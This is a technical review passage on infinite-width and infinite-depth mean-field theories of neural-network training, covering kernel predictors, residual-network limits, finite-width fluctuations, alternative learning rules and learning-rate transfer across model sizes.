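Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, turned the regression formula into a numerical method. The final kernel generally cannot be found by solving the equations for the resting state without following training, because those equations have infinitely many solutions. In the example, they fix the error and ⟨h²⟩ but not the distribution of h. If the neuron is linear, weight decay removes the difference h − z, while training only rescales the sum h + z, so the final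 distribution keeps the shape that h + z had at the start. Lauditi and colleagues confirmed this dependence on the initial distribution with a linear network whose initial weights followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. At the end of training, the preactivations were not Gaussian, though their second moment and the error had the predicted values.

Lauditi and colleagues' solver therefore still simulates all of training with the alternating algorithm, adding decay to the single-neuron equations, and its computation still scales as P³T³. Their method does give a simple formula for the final predictions, which shows how the learned kernel produces them. As written, the algorithm draws the forward and backward random fields without response functions. This is exact for one hidden layer, the depth at which they tested this predictor.

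One test used a network with 5,000 hidden neurons trained on 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. Kernel regression with the final kernel reproduced the network's outputs on new images only when the network was trained with weight decay. At γ₀ = 0.3, the learned kernel had a lower test loss than the lazy kernel on larger training sets, but the lazy kernel did better over a range of small training sets because feature learning overfit. A convolutional network with one hidden layer agreed similarly closely with the theory.

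### A Bayesian network

Adding random noise to the weight updates removes the dependence on the past. Gradient flow with decay and noise of temperature 1/β eventually visits each setting of the weights with probability proportional to

exp(−βγ²·loss − λ|θ|²/2),

wherever it started. This is also a Bayesian posterior, in which the weights have a Gaussian prior and the loss plays the part of the evidence. The factor γ² = γ₀²N strengthens the evidence as the network widens, because otherwise the prior would overwhelm it.

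Lauditi and colleagues let the training time go to infinity before the width, and time then disappears from the theory. Each layer has a P × P feature kernel Φˡ and a conjugate matrix Φ̂ˡ, and the final prediction for squared error is

f(x) = Φ(x)ᵀ (Φ + (λ/β) I)⁻¹ y,

with the last layer's kernel. The preactivations h of a typical neuron on the training inputs have a density proportional to

exp(−(λ/2) hᵀS⁻¹h) · exp(−½ φ(h)ᵀ Φ̂ˡ φ(h)),

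where S is the kernel of the layer below. The first factor is the Gaussian of a lazy network. The second changes its shape to suit the task, and it becomes 1 when γ₀ = 0. The correct matrices solve a minimisation over the kernels Φ, each step of which contains a maximisation over the conjugate matrices.

For nonlinear neurons, the solver still needs samples. In every iteration, it draws a fresh batch of vectors h from the Gaussian factor and weights each by the second factor (importance sampling). The problem is still much smaller than simulating training. For 1,000 examples, a kernel takes 8 megabytes however long training lasts, compared with 8 terabytes for a kernel with 1,000 time steps. When Φ̂ˡ is large, a few samples carry most of the weight, and the estimate becomes noisy.

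In linear networks the Gaussian averages have exact formulas and no sampling is necessary. For uncorrelated inputs, a target vector of length 1, λ = 1 and no noise (β → ∞), the kernel of layer l along the target direction is

c_l = (1 + γ₀²/c_L)ˡ.

With five hidden layers and γ₀ = 1, the kernel values from the first layer to the last are 1.29, 1.65, 2.12, 2.73 and 3.51, so the kernel grows by the same factor in every layer. For one hidden layer the formula gives 1.62, whereas gradient flow without noise or weight decay ends at 1.41. The Bayesian theory therefore does not give the kernel that ordinary training reaches, even at the same γ₀.

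The deepest nonlinear test used a rectifier network with five hidden layers, with weights sampled from the posterior given 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. As γ₀ increased, the last layer's kernel aligned with the labels first and the earlier layers followed. The theory reproduced the trained kernels, but Lauditi and colleagues started the solver from noisy copies of those kernels. The test therefore shows that the network's kernels are a stable solution of the equations, but not that the solver would find them from a neutral starting point.

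### Residual networks as gradient descent on a continuous model

The memory terms in the mean-field equations come from eliminating the weights. For one class of residual networks, Louis-Pierre Chaintron, Lénaïc Chizat and Javier Maass obtain a limit without them by keeping the weights of a typical neuron. Their paper, *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, dates from November 2026. It considers L blocks with M neurons each, acting on a signal h with D coordinates:

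hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + (1/(LM)) Σⱼ bⱼ φ(aⱼ·hˡ⁻¹).

Here a and b are a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. An input embedding turns x into h⁰, and an output embedding turns the last signal into the prediction.

The factor 1/L matters. Before training, the outgoing weights have random signs, so the contributions of the LM neurons nearly cancel and the signal passes through almost unchanged. Training correlates b with a, and the contributions then add up. As the depth grows, the layer number becomes a continuous variable s between 0 and 1, and the signal obeys the ordinary differential equation

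dh/ds = ⟨b(s) φ(a(s)·h(s))⟩,

where the average runs over the neurons at depth s. The weights in this average start out Gaussian and then follow gradient descent on the loss of this continuous model. Hence the name "Gaussian mean ODE".

Because the Gaussian weights are rotationally symmetric, the signal also stays in the space spanned by the initial input embeddings and the output directions. Taking D to infinity is therefore equivalent to using a signal whose dimension is at most the number of input coordinates plus the number of outputs.

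With one input number x and one output, the signal has two coordinates. It starts at (x, 0), and the prediction is the second coordinate at s = 1. Let the weights have variance 1 and keep the embeddings fixed. At the start the average is zero, so the network predicts 0. After one small gradient step of size η towards a target y, the prediction is about

ηy (⟨φ(ax)²⟩ + x²⟨φ′(ax)²⟩),

where a is a standard Gaussian number. The first term comes from the change in the outgoing weights and the second from the change in the incoming ones. The bracket is the NTK of an ordinary network with one hidden layer, a feature kernel plus a gradient kernel times x².

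### Recovering the memory terms

Gradient descent on this model and the DMFT equations describe the same dynamics. Take a single training example, and let g_t be the backward signal at training step t, meaning minus the derivative of the loss with respect to h. After k steps, a neuron's outgoing weights are their initial values b₀ plus the updates η φ(a_t·h_t) g_t from all earlier steps t. Substituting this sum into the differential equation gives

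dh_k/ds = ⟨b₀ φ(a_k·h_k)⟩ + η Σ ⟨φ(a_t·h_t) φ(a_k·h_k)⟩ g_t.

The last average is the feature kernel between steps t and k. The first term looks unfamiliar, but b₀ is Gaussian, and integration by parts turns it into a derivative:

⟨b₀ φ(a_k·h_k)⟩ = ⟨∂φ(a_k·h_k)/∂b₀⟩.

This is Stein's lemma, which also produced the response functions in the path-integral derivation. The activation at step k depends on b₀ because earlier backward signals passed through b₀ and changed the incoming weights a. The derivative therefore measures how a backward signal affects later activations, which is what A measures. In the example with one input number, this term gives the part of the prediction that contains φ′.

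Eliminating the weights thus introduces the response function and the two-time kernels. If one instead stores a and b for each neuron, the next training step depends only on their current values.

An average over neurons remains, and it has no closed formula in general when φ is nonlinear. One therefore evaluates it with a finite number of neurons at a finite number of depths, which amounts to training a residual network with a low-dimensional signal. With 100 training examples and one output, the signal needs at most 101 coordinates. For 50 depths with 1,000 neurons each, the incoming and outgoing weights are about ten million numbers and take 81 megabytes, regardless of the number of training steps. A single DMFT kernel for 100 examples and 1,000 steps takes 80 gigabytes.

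### The error bound and its conditions

The main theorem compares the predictions of a finite network with those of the limit. With high probability, the difference after a fixed number of gradient steps is at most a constant times

1/L + √(D/(LM)) + √(μᵣ₊₁ + μᵣ₊₂ + …) + √(r/D),

apart from logarithmic factors. The first two terms, from finite depth and a finite number of neurons, already appeared in the bound of *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*. The μ's are the eigenvalues, in decreasing order, of a covariance matrix that describes the embedded inputs and the output directions. One may choose r to make the sum of the last two terms as small as possible. They measure how well D random coordinates preserve the geometry of the data.

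For D = M = 1,000 and L = 100, the first two terms are 0.01 and 0.1. If the data and outputs occupy only ten directions, setting r = 10 makes the third term zero and the fourth, √(r/D), equal to 0.1. If the eigenvalues fall like 1/j², the best choice is r ≈ √D, and the last two terms add up to about 0.36. When the internal weights are initially Gaussian, using embeddings aligned with the main directions of the data instead of random ones removes the √(r/D) term. In experiments, the error in the hidden signal followed a slightly sharper version of the bound, while the error in the output fell faster.

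The activation function must have bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes the rectifier. The data must be bounded, and the slope of the loss must change at a bounded rate. LM must be much larger than D, but M can be as small as 1. An earlier version of the proof also required D to be at most of order M. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the argument that removes this condition, in response to a single prompt. The constants do not depend on the size of the network, the dataset or the input, but they may grow exponentially or faster with the number of training steps, so the theorem is no guarantee for long training runs.

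### What the history terms hide

Chaintron, Chizat and Maass argue that DMFT for residual networks is hard to justify fully and requires D to grow in proportion to M. They object mainly that correlations across training steps make the limiting equations hard to analyse and obscure that the network follows gradient descent on a loss. They see no clear advantage in the DMFT form once the continuous model is available.

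They support this by using the optimisation structure to show that, for parameters a distance d ≤ 1 apart, the gradients of the limiting loss differ by at most a constant times d√(1 + ln(1/d)). The square root is only 2.4 at d = 0.01, so this bound is almost proportional to d. Proofs that gradient descent lowers a loss usually start from such regularity, and here it also implies that gradient flow has a unique solution for at least a short time.

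The paper also acknowledges that DMFT covers a broader range of architectures and scalings. Its argument relies on the 1/L factor, which makes the initial random contributions average out. If the factor is 1/√L, as in the very deep networks that Bordelon and Pehlevan studied, those contributions remain as noise along the depth of the network, and the limit is a stochastic equation that the theorem does not cover. Each block must also use the signal only through inner products with its internal weights, whose initial distribution need not be Gaussian if the activation function is smooth enough. The argument does not apply to fully connected networks without residual connections, which still require the kernels and response functions.

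## Comparisons with trained networks of finite width

Real networks have finitely many neurons, so the infinite-width equations are useful only if their solutions are close to the behavior of trained networks. Bordelon and Pehlevan checked this by training fully connected networks with full-batch gradient descent and measuring their kernels throughout training. They solved the mean-field equations for the same inputs, targets and γ₀. These determine the solution, so there are no parameters to fit.

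### Three hidden layers and ten images

The main test used a network with three hidden layers of 2,500 tanh neurons, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Solving the equations for such a network requires the full sampling procedure, including the response functions A and B.

The loss fell faster for larger γ₀, as predicted. The theory reproduced the distribution of preactivations before and after training, and the final kernels Φ and G in each layer. It also matched the kernels between pairs of training times, summed over the ten images. The memory terms depend on these two-time kernels, so comparing them tests more of the theory than comparing only the final state.

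To measure the agreement at different widths, they used a cosine similarity:

score = Σ Φ_theory Φ_network / (|Φ_theory| |Φ_network|).

The sum runs over all pairs of inputs and times, and |Φ| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means the two kernels are proportional. Over ten random initializations per width, the agreement was nearly perfect at widths of about 500 and above.

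The score is not very sensitive to errors. If the network's kernel differs from the prediction by a random error of relative size ε, the score is about 1 − ε²/2, so an error of 10 percent still scores 0.995. The score can also be high when a prediction misses feature learning. In the solvable linear network with one hidden layer, ten uncorrelated inputs and a target vector of length 1, the lazy kernel scores 0.993 against the true final kernel at γ₀ = 1, although it includes none of the change due to training. At γ₀ = 3 it scores 0.88. A high score is therefore good evidence for the theory only when the features change a lot. The score also does not depend on the overall size of the kernel, but the loss curves do, because the size of the neural tangent kernel sets the speed of learning.

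Another test used the rectifier network described earlier, whose single hidden layer of 2,000 neurons developed heavy-tailed preactivations at large γ₀. The theory matched this distribution, the loss and the final kernels. It also predicted a wider spread of pre-gradients z as γ₀ increased. With one hidden layer, sampling the theory is the same as training a wide network from zero output, so this agreement mainly shows that 2,000 neurons are enough for the averages to converge.

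The other test used linear networks, whose equations can be solved without sampling, so any mismatch comes from the network's finite width or the time grid. In a network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on 20 examples, the predicted kernels matched the measured ones in every layer. Apart from the score, which came from ten repeats, each of these comparisons used a single trained network.

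### Why errors build up across layers

In the main test, the errors in Φ were largest in the last hidden layer and those in G were largest in the first. In their paper on learning rules, Bordelon and Pehlevan explain this pattern with a calculation for a lazy network and a single input with x·x/D = 1. They multiply the rectifier by √2 so that Φ and G equal 1 in every layer at infinite width.

In a finite network, Φˡ is an average of φ(h)² over N neurons. This quantity has a variance of 5 across neurons, so each layer adds a random error with variance 5/N. The layer also passes on the full error from below, because a kernel that is 3 percent too large in one layer makes the next one 3 percent too large on average. The new errors are independent, so their variances add up:

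Var(Φˡ) = 5l/N and Var(Gˡ) = 5(L + 1 − l)/N.

The error in Φ accumulates as a random walk with one step per layer from the input to the output. The error in G accumulates the same way from the output to the input, because the backward pass computes G in that order. Each step adds 5/N to the relative variance for ReLU neurons and 2/N for linear neurons, where N is the width. For three hidden layers of 500 ReLU neurons, the relative standard deviations of Φ are 10, 14 and 17 percent from the first layer to the last, and those of G are 17, 14 and 10 percent. Tanh neurons saturate, so they pass on only part of an error in the size of their input, and the variance does not grow exactly linearly with depth.

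### A theory of the fluctuations

*Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) extends this kind of calculation to the whole of training. It starts from the path-integral density exp(N·S), now for the kernels and predictions together, and approximates it by a Gaussian with covariance Σ/N, where Σ is the negative inverse Hessian of S. A single network therefore deviates from the infinite-width solution by order 1/√N, while the average over many networks deviates by order 1/N.

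The covariance has the form

Σ = D⁻¹ κ (D⁻¹)ᵀ.

The matrix κ contains the variances across neurons, such as the 5 above, that each kernel would have if everything else stayed fixed. The matrix D describes how a change in one quantity affects the others. An error in one layer's kernel changes the next layer's kernel, the kernels change the predictions, and the prediction errors change the later kernels. In their earlier papers, Bordelon and Pehlevan overlooked the fluctuations of the predictions, which are needed to close the equations for feature learning.

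In general, the matrices have on the order of P⁴T⁴ entries for P examples and T time steps. Ten examples and 100 time steps would give 10¹² entries, or 8 terabytes. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore solved the special cases of lazy training, networks with one hidden layer, and deep linear networks. Neither the original derivation nor the expansion is a rigorous proof.

### Fluctuations in lazy training

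A lazy network's kernel is random but does not change during training. Suppose that there is one training example with target y and that the network's initial output has been subtracted. A network with kernel K then has the error ye⁻ᴷᵗ. If K has mean λ and variance κ/N, the variance of the error is approximately

κy²t²e⁻²λᵗ/N.

The standard deviation of the error starts at zero, peaks at t = 1/λ, and returns to zero because every network eventually fits the example. In the rectifier example from the first section, λ = 1 and κ = 3, so the peak is about 0.64/√N. For 100 neurons this is 0.064, compared with an average error of 0.37 at that time.

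With several examples, random kernel entries mix the errors of different examples, so the variance along one direction depends on all the other directions. Bordelon and Pehlevan tested their formula on 500 ReLU networks with 100 neurons each, trained on ten random examples at γ₀ = 0.05. The average errors followed the infinite-width prediction, and the variance along each eigenvector of the kernel also matched the theory.

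### How feature learning reduces the variance

When the kernel can change, the fluctuations partly correct themselves. A network that starts with an unusually small kernel learns slowly, so it accumulates more error, which makes its kernel grow more.

A linear network with one hidden layer and one training example with target 1 shows this exactly. At any width, K² − 4γ₀²f² stays constant during training. Since every network ends at f = 1, the final kernel is close to √(K₀² + 4γ₀²). The initial kernel K₀ is random, with mean 2 and standard deviation 2/√N. For 256 neurons this gives the following values.

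| γ₀ | Average final K | Standard deviation | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.125 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 0.088 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 6.32 | 0.040 | 0.6% |

At large γ₀ the final kernel is almost entirely determined by the target, and the starting value hardly matters.

Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same effect in 1,000 tanh networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, each trained on one example. Squared deviations from the infinite-width theory were proportional to 1/N, and the theory predicted the variances accurately. The variance of the training error peaked earlier and at a lower value when γ₀ was larger. The variance of the kernel rose and then fell below its starting value. Predictions on a second input, outside the training set, still varied between networks at the end of training, but less for larger γ₀. The variance κ across individual neurons increased with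 γ₀, so the reductions at larger γ₀ come from the feedback between errors and kernels.

Stronger feature learning has mixed effects in deeper networks. In a linear network with three hidden layers, it raised the peak variance of the training error and widened the gap between the variances of different layers' feature kernels, but it lowered the final variance of the neural tangent kernel relative to its squared mean. Richer training therefore brings the kernels of a deep network closer to their infinite-width values in relative terms, though the predictions may vary more during training.

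The theory also matches trained networks when the learning rate is large. For squared error, a step of size η multiplies the error by about 1 − ηK, where K is the kernel, so the error grows once K exceeds 2/η. Networks trained with large steps often hover around this threshold, which researchers call the edge of stability. In networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and strong feature learning, the kernel rose to 2/η and oscillated around it, as the infinite-width equations predict. The variance between networks decreased during training, even though one might expect the oscillations to amplify small differences.

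Other work supports the 1/√N scaling for residual networks. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) reports that the output error on 128 inputs fell roughly as 1/√N with the width N throughout 15 training steps. In *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026) prove a corresponding bound for nonlinear residual networks. Its width-dependent part contains 1/√D, where D is the dimension of the signal passed between blocks, and the bound matches the measured error in that signal. If the depth and both widths are chosen to minimise the bound, the error falls as the number of parameters to the power −1/6, so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many parameters.

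### More examples need wider networks

The fluctuations also depend on the number of training examples P. For a linear network with one hidden layer, trained on P uncorrelated inputs with a target vector of fixed length, the error vector at infinite width always points along the target vector. At finite width N, random kernel entries of order 1/√N also produce errors in the other P − 1 directions, and the squares of these errors add up to order P/N.

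In the lazy limit, the squared error in these directions is t²(P − 1)/N times the squared error along the target, to leading order. At t = 1, when the loss has fallen to about 2 percent of its starting value, a network of 1,000 neurons has 1 percent more loss from this error with 10 examples, and twice the loss with 1,000 examples. Bordelon and Pehlevan's experiments agreed with their formula when P was much smaller than N, but not when the two were comparable, because higher-order terms matter there. Stronger feature learning reduced the variance here too. If training draws new examples at every step, the variance grows with D/N instead, where D is the number of input coordinates.

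### Other learning rules

Neuroscientists consider backpropagation implausible for the brain because the backward connections would have to copy the forward ones continually. In their paper on learning rules, Bordelon and Pehlevan applied dynamical mean-field theory to several alternatives. These rules replace the true gradient field g with a substitute signal g̃ in every update except that of the output weights, which follow the true gradient.

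| Rule | Signal used in the update | Kernel K in the lazy limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | True gradient field | Sum of Gˡ⁺¹Φˡ over layers |
| Feedback alignment | Errors sent back through fixed weights that have correlation ρ with the initial forward weights | Same sum, with layer l multiplied by ρᴸ⁻ˡ |
| Direct feedback alignment | One fixed random number per neuron, times the slope of φ | Φᴸ |
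| Error-modulated Hebbian learning | The neuron's own activation times the error | Φᴸ |
| Gated linear network | True gradient, with fixed gates in place of the slope of φ | Equal contributions from all layers |

The change in a prediction now combines the true gradient of the output with an update that contains g̃. The kernel that governs learning is therefore

K(x, x′; t) = Σ G̃ˡ⁺¹(x, x′; t, t) Φˡ(x, x′; t, t), with G̃ = ⟨g g̃⟩.

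G̃ measures how well the substitute agrees with the true gradient, and it need not be symmetric in x and x′. The single-neuron equation for the preactivation becomes

hˡ(x, t) = uˡ(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ [Aˡ⁻¹gˡ + (Cˡ⁻¹ + Δ(x′, s)Φˡ⁻¹) g̃ˡ],

where the sum runs over training examples x′, the kernels are taken at (x, x′; t, s), and the fields at (x′, s). The new response function C appears because the fixed feedback weights of feedback alignment are correlated with the initial forward weights, and it vanishes when ρ = 0.

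According to the table, feedback alignment with ρ = 0 is no better in the lazy limit than training the output weights alone, because the hidden layers' updates are unrelated to the true gradients. When γ₀ is above zero, the forward weights adapt to the fixed feedback weights, and G̃ grows from zero.

The simulation described earlier, in which a gated network kept nearly Gaussian preactivations, also included feedback alignment with ρ = 0 and the Hebbian rule. For both rules and for gradient descent, the theory predicted the loss, the kernels and the distribution of preactivations. The final kernels differed clearly between rules. Feedback alignment began with the kernel least aligned with the targets but ended with one more aligned than gradient descent's.

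The solvable linear network with uncorrelated inputs shows how this can happen. Let τ again be γ₀ times the accumulated error along the target direction. Under feedback alignment, g̃ is constant, so a neuron's preactivation in that direction is h₀ + g̃τ, and the feature kernel is 1 + τ² instead of cosh 2τ. Training ends when (1 + ρ)τ + τ³/2 = γ₀y. For y = 1, the final feature kernel along the target direction is as follows.

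| γ₀ | Gradient descent | Feedback alignment, ρ = 0 | Feedback alignment, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.39 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 7.10 | 5.97 |

With ρ = 0, learning starts at half the speed of gradient descent, so more error accumulates, and the features move further unless γ₀ is large. A higher correlation ρ speeds up the start of learning and therefore leaves the features less time to change. Even with ρ = 1, the rule differs from gradient descent because the feedback weights stay at their initial values. In linear networks with three hidden layers, a larger ρ likewise gave better agreement between true and substitute gradients but less alignment of the kernels with the task.

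In the solvable network trained with the Hebbian rule, by contrast, the kernel of each example with itself grows at a rate that depends on that example's error, and different examples do not interact. The kernel grows but does not come to reflect which examples share a target.

The most demanding test used direct feedback alignment in a tanh network with three hidden layers of up to 4,000 neurons. Larger γ₀ sped up training, as the theory predicted. The last layer's kernel also came to depend almost entirely on the targets. The squared error of the predicted kernel K fell as 1/N and was smaller for larger γ₀, as in networks trained by gradient descent.

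*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) studies predictive coding, another alternative to backpropagation, in which the activations adjust before each weight update. In linear networks that still learn features at infinite width, predictive coding becomes equivalent to backpropagation as the width grows.

### From ten examples to whole datasets

Because of the computation required, the tests of the sampled nonlinear theory used only about ten examples. At widths of 500 to 4,000, P/N is 2 percent or less, so the fluctuation theory predicts close agreement. The tests are strong evidence that the equations are correct, especially with three hidden layers, where the response functions matter. They provide little evidence about whether a large network trained on a large dataset is close to its infinite-width limit, or how well such a network generalises.

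In a more realistic experiment from the 2023 paper on fluctuations, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained groups of eight convolutional networks on the full CIFAR-10 dataset at several widths and averaged the outputs within each group. The averaged predictions of narrower networks were worse and improved more slowly. Averaging removes most of the variance between initializations, so that variance is probably not the only effect of finite width.

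According to the theory, this comes from a shift of order 1/N in the average kernel, which sets the speed of training. The measured training rate was linear in 1/N for wide networks but deviated from the line at widths below about 100. The straight line fitted well on a subset of 64 images, which suggests that higher-order corrections matter at greater widths when the training set is larger. Each network in a group saw the same batches in the same order, so averaging did not remove the noise from the choice of batches.

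*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* similarly finds that the limit of growing width at fixed batch size and number of steps describes wide convolutional networks well on simple tasks such as CIFAR-10, but overestimates performance when the total amount of training data is large compared with the size of the model. For linear networks, the paper calculates corrections that depend on Bt/N, where B is the batch size, t the number of steps and N the width. With batches of 256 and a width of 1,000, this ratio reaches 1 after four steps.

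## Other architectures and the transfer of learning rates across network sizes

Nobody can solve the mean-field equations for a modern image or language model, because the kernels would be far too large, so researchers test one of the theory's predictions instead. The equations depend on γ₀, the depth, the data and the learning rate, but not on the width N. Networks that have the same γ₀ and differ only in width therefore approximate the same limit and should train alike.

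### Different widths at the same γ₀

This prediction matters in practice because training a large model takes too much computation to repeat with many learning rates. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's scaling the learning rate is η₀γ₀²N, and an engineer has to choose η₀. As the width grows, the curve of final loss against η₀ approaches that of the infinitely wide network. If that limiting curve has one clear minimum, the best η₀ also converges, so the engineer can find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one. This is called hyperparameter transfer, after the hyperparameters, which are the settings a person fixes before training. A training step at width 4,096 takes about 256 times as much computation as one at width 256, so trying 20 learning rates on the small network takes about 8 percent of the computation of one large run.

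In 2022 Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the prediction on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and have channels in place of neurons. Networks with four hidden layers and either 250 or 500 channels learned to tell boats from planes in CIFAR-10. At a given γ₀, the test loss, the test error and the alignment of the last layer's kernel with the labels were nearly the same at both widths throughout training. Networks with a larger γ₀ trained faster, and their kernels changed more.

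Bordelon and Pehlevan did not solve the equations for these networks, so the agreement supports the existence of a limit but not the accuracy of any particular solution. An approximation that sets the response functions to zero could pass the same test because its predictions do not depend on width, even though it gives the wrong kernels in deep networks. The widths tested also differ by just a factor of two, so a deviation proportional to 1/N would shrink only by half between them.

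### Very deep residual networks

Learning rates tuned under µP carry over from narrow networks to wide ones, but not from shallow networks to deep ones. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (Bordelon, Noci and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with the residual scaling introduced earlier, which multiplies what each of the L layers adds to the signal by 1/√L. With linear neurons and without this factor, each layer adds an independent random vector as large as the signal, so the signal's mean square doubles at every layer. It reaches 1,024 times its initial value after 10 layers and about 10¹⁵ times after 50. With the factor, each layer multiplies the mean square by 1 + 1/L, so the total growth stays below e ≈ 2.72 at any depth.

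In the limit of infinite width and depth, depth becomes continuous and the layers' random contributions remain as Gaussian noise along it. The resulting equations are as hard to solve as those for ordinary networks. Bordelon and colleagues solved them for linear networks after one gradient step, and their solution matched the kernels of networks with width 1,000 and about 100 layers.

Their main evidence is again how the best learning rate changes with network size. After 20 passes through CIFAR-10, the best rate for convolutional networks under µP was the same at different widths but changed with depth. With the 1/√L factor, it stayed the same across widths and depths. Normalization layers, which rescale activations and are common in practice, reduced the change with depth, but transfer was more consistent when the 1/√L factor was used. Vision transformers trained on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet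 with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size of each weight, showed the same transfer. Good values of momentum, weight decay and γ₀ also transferred across depths.

They also measured how close finite networks were to the limit. Since they could not compute the limit, they approximated it by averaging the predictions of several networks with 512 channels and 128 layers. After 250 steps, width determined most of the error in narrow networks, while in wide networks the error fell with depth as 1/L. Because the approximation came from trained networks, this comparison can show that networks converge but cannot reveal an error in the equations for the limit.

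The best learning rate was the same across network sizes, even though deeper and wider networks reached clearly lower losses, so the smaller ones were not close to the limit. This puzzled them, and they left the explanation open.

Chaintron and colleagues studied how a residual network's proportions affect its distance from the limit. In runs of 15 steps on ten random examples, the output error was smaller than their theorem guarantees. They conjecture that this error is of order 1/L + D/(LM) + 1/√D, for L blocks with M hidden neurons and a signal of dimension D. If so, M and D should both grow as L², so a model with 32 times as many parameters would have twice the depth and four times both widths. They also found that training tends to a different limit if D/(LM) does not go to zero.

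### Transformers

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image. Each token has a vector, and successive layers add to it. In an attention layer, each head scores every pair of tokens by taking the inner product of a key vector and a query vector, each with N entries. The head turns these scores into weights and uses them to mix information from different tokens. With H heads, each token's vector has NH entries.

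In *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024) derived a mean-field theory of multi-head transformers and took the head size N, the number of heads H and the depth L to infinity in turn.

The right scaling for the scores depends on the head size N. Before training, keys and queries are independent, so the N products in a score have random signs and add up to about √N. The original transformer therefore divides the scores by √N. Training correlates keys with queries, so the sum can grow like N, and µP divides by N. Bordelon and colleagues show that keeping the division by √N and making the keys and queries move less fails for stochastic gradient descent, because the backward signals diverge with N after two or more steps.

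Dividing by N makes each score an average over the head's N entries, which converges to a deterministic value as N grows. All heads have the same statistics, so their scores converge to the same value, and infinitely many such heads compute no more than one. In vision transformers with 16 heads, trained for 2,500 steps on a large synthetic version of CIFAR-10, the variance of the scores across heads fell as 1/N² with division by N but did not fall with division by √N.

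The heads stay different if their number H grows while their size N stays fixed. Each head then follows an independent random process, as each neuron does in an ordinary wide layer. The N entries within a head still influence one another, and the scores need not be Gaussian. The rest of the network responds only to averages over heads, which become deterministic. In two-layer vision transformers with N = 4, the squared distance between the outputs and a proxy for the limit fell as 1/H early in training and more slowly later. Chaintron and colleagues state that their convergence theorem extends formally to this limit, where the transformer's keys and queries have bounded size.

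Scaling block outputs with depth involves a trade-off. To change a token's vector by order one, each of L blocks has to contribute a change of order 1/L. If a factor 1/√L multiplies each block's output, the output has to change by only about 1/√L, so the weights inside every block are effectively frozen as L goes to infinity. If the factor is 1/L, these weights do learn, but the blocks' random contributions before training add up to only about 1/√L, so the initial kernel loses much of its structure and early training is slower. When both the head size and the depth go to infinity with the 1/√L factor, the attention scores stay at zero throughout training, and attention only averages over tokens.

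Bordelon and colleagues also trained small language models on C4, a collection of web text, for 10,000 steps. The base model had four layers and eight heads of size eight. Adding heads lowered the loss under both ways of scaling the scores. When the scores were averages, enlarging the heads helped about as much as adding heads. With division by √N it helped much more, as one would expect if averaging makes the heads alike. Adding layers helped little. These results bear on what happens in different limits, as well as on whether a limit exists. But the runs used Adam, for which the theory offers only rough scaling rules, and nobody solved the transformer equations for comparison.

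*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. The paper takes the width, depth, number of experts and expert size to infinity together, with the fraction of active experts fixed. A token's vector then depends on an average over experts, and each expert's output is an average over its own neurons. The limit depends on the active fraction but not on the number of experts or their relative size. According to Jiang and colleagues, the simpler arguments behind µP, which cover only the size of each update, cannot establish this.

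They started from a model with width 512, eight layers and four experts, one of them active, and enlarged one dimension at a time, up to about two billion total parameters. The best learning rate and initial weight size after a billion tokens of training stayed the same as the model grew. They do not expect these values to transfer when the fraction of active experts changes, because each expert then learns from a different number of tokens per batch. Their experiments partly confirmed this.

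### Outliers in the weight spectrum

Changes in the weight matrices help to explain why a learning rate can transfer even when the loss does not. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches vectors along perpendicular directions. If an N × N matrix W has independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/N, its singular values fill a continuous band, the bulk, from 0 to 2. Each training step adds an outer product of backward signals and activations to the matrix. Suppose the added term is θuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors independent of W. As long as θ is at most 1, the largest singular value stays at 2, and the update can't be detected from the singular values. When θ exceeds 1, one singular value leaves the bulk and moves to θ + 1/θ, which is 2.5 for θ = 2. Mathematicians call this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

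In a trained network, u and v depend on W because the backward pass reuses it. In an extreme case, v points along Wᵀu. The added term then multiplies W by I + θuuᵀ, and a classical result for covariance matrices implies that an outlier appears when θ exceeds √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. This is a much weaker update than is needed when u and v are independent of W.

In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (May 2026), Clarissa Lauditi, Cengiz Pehlevan and Blake Bordelon calculate the outliers for updates of this kind. They first solve the mean-field equations for the kernels and response functions, then build a matrix from these quantities. The outliers are the values at which its determinant is zero. If training adds S outer products, the matrix has 4S rows, so 100 steps with batches of 32 examples give 12,800 rows.

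For tanh networks with three hidden layers, trained on a quadratic function of one direction in a ten-dimensional input, the theory's solution predicted both the kernels and the largest eigenvalue of the weights. For convolutional residual networks on CIFAR-10, the comparison could only be qualitative. With 256 to 2,048 channels, the bulk of the spectrum stayed in place over thousands of steps while a few outliers left it, and the outliers followed similar paths at all widths.

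The largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel affects learning rates through the edge of stability, because it sets the largest stable rate. In deep linear networks trained on random data, the best learning rate transfers across widths under µP but not under the NTK scaling. The eigenvalue grew along nearly the same curve at every width under µP, whereas the curve depended strongly on width under the NTK scaling. The loss, by contrast, depends on all the directions the network has to learn, including many that a narrow network learns poorly.

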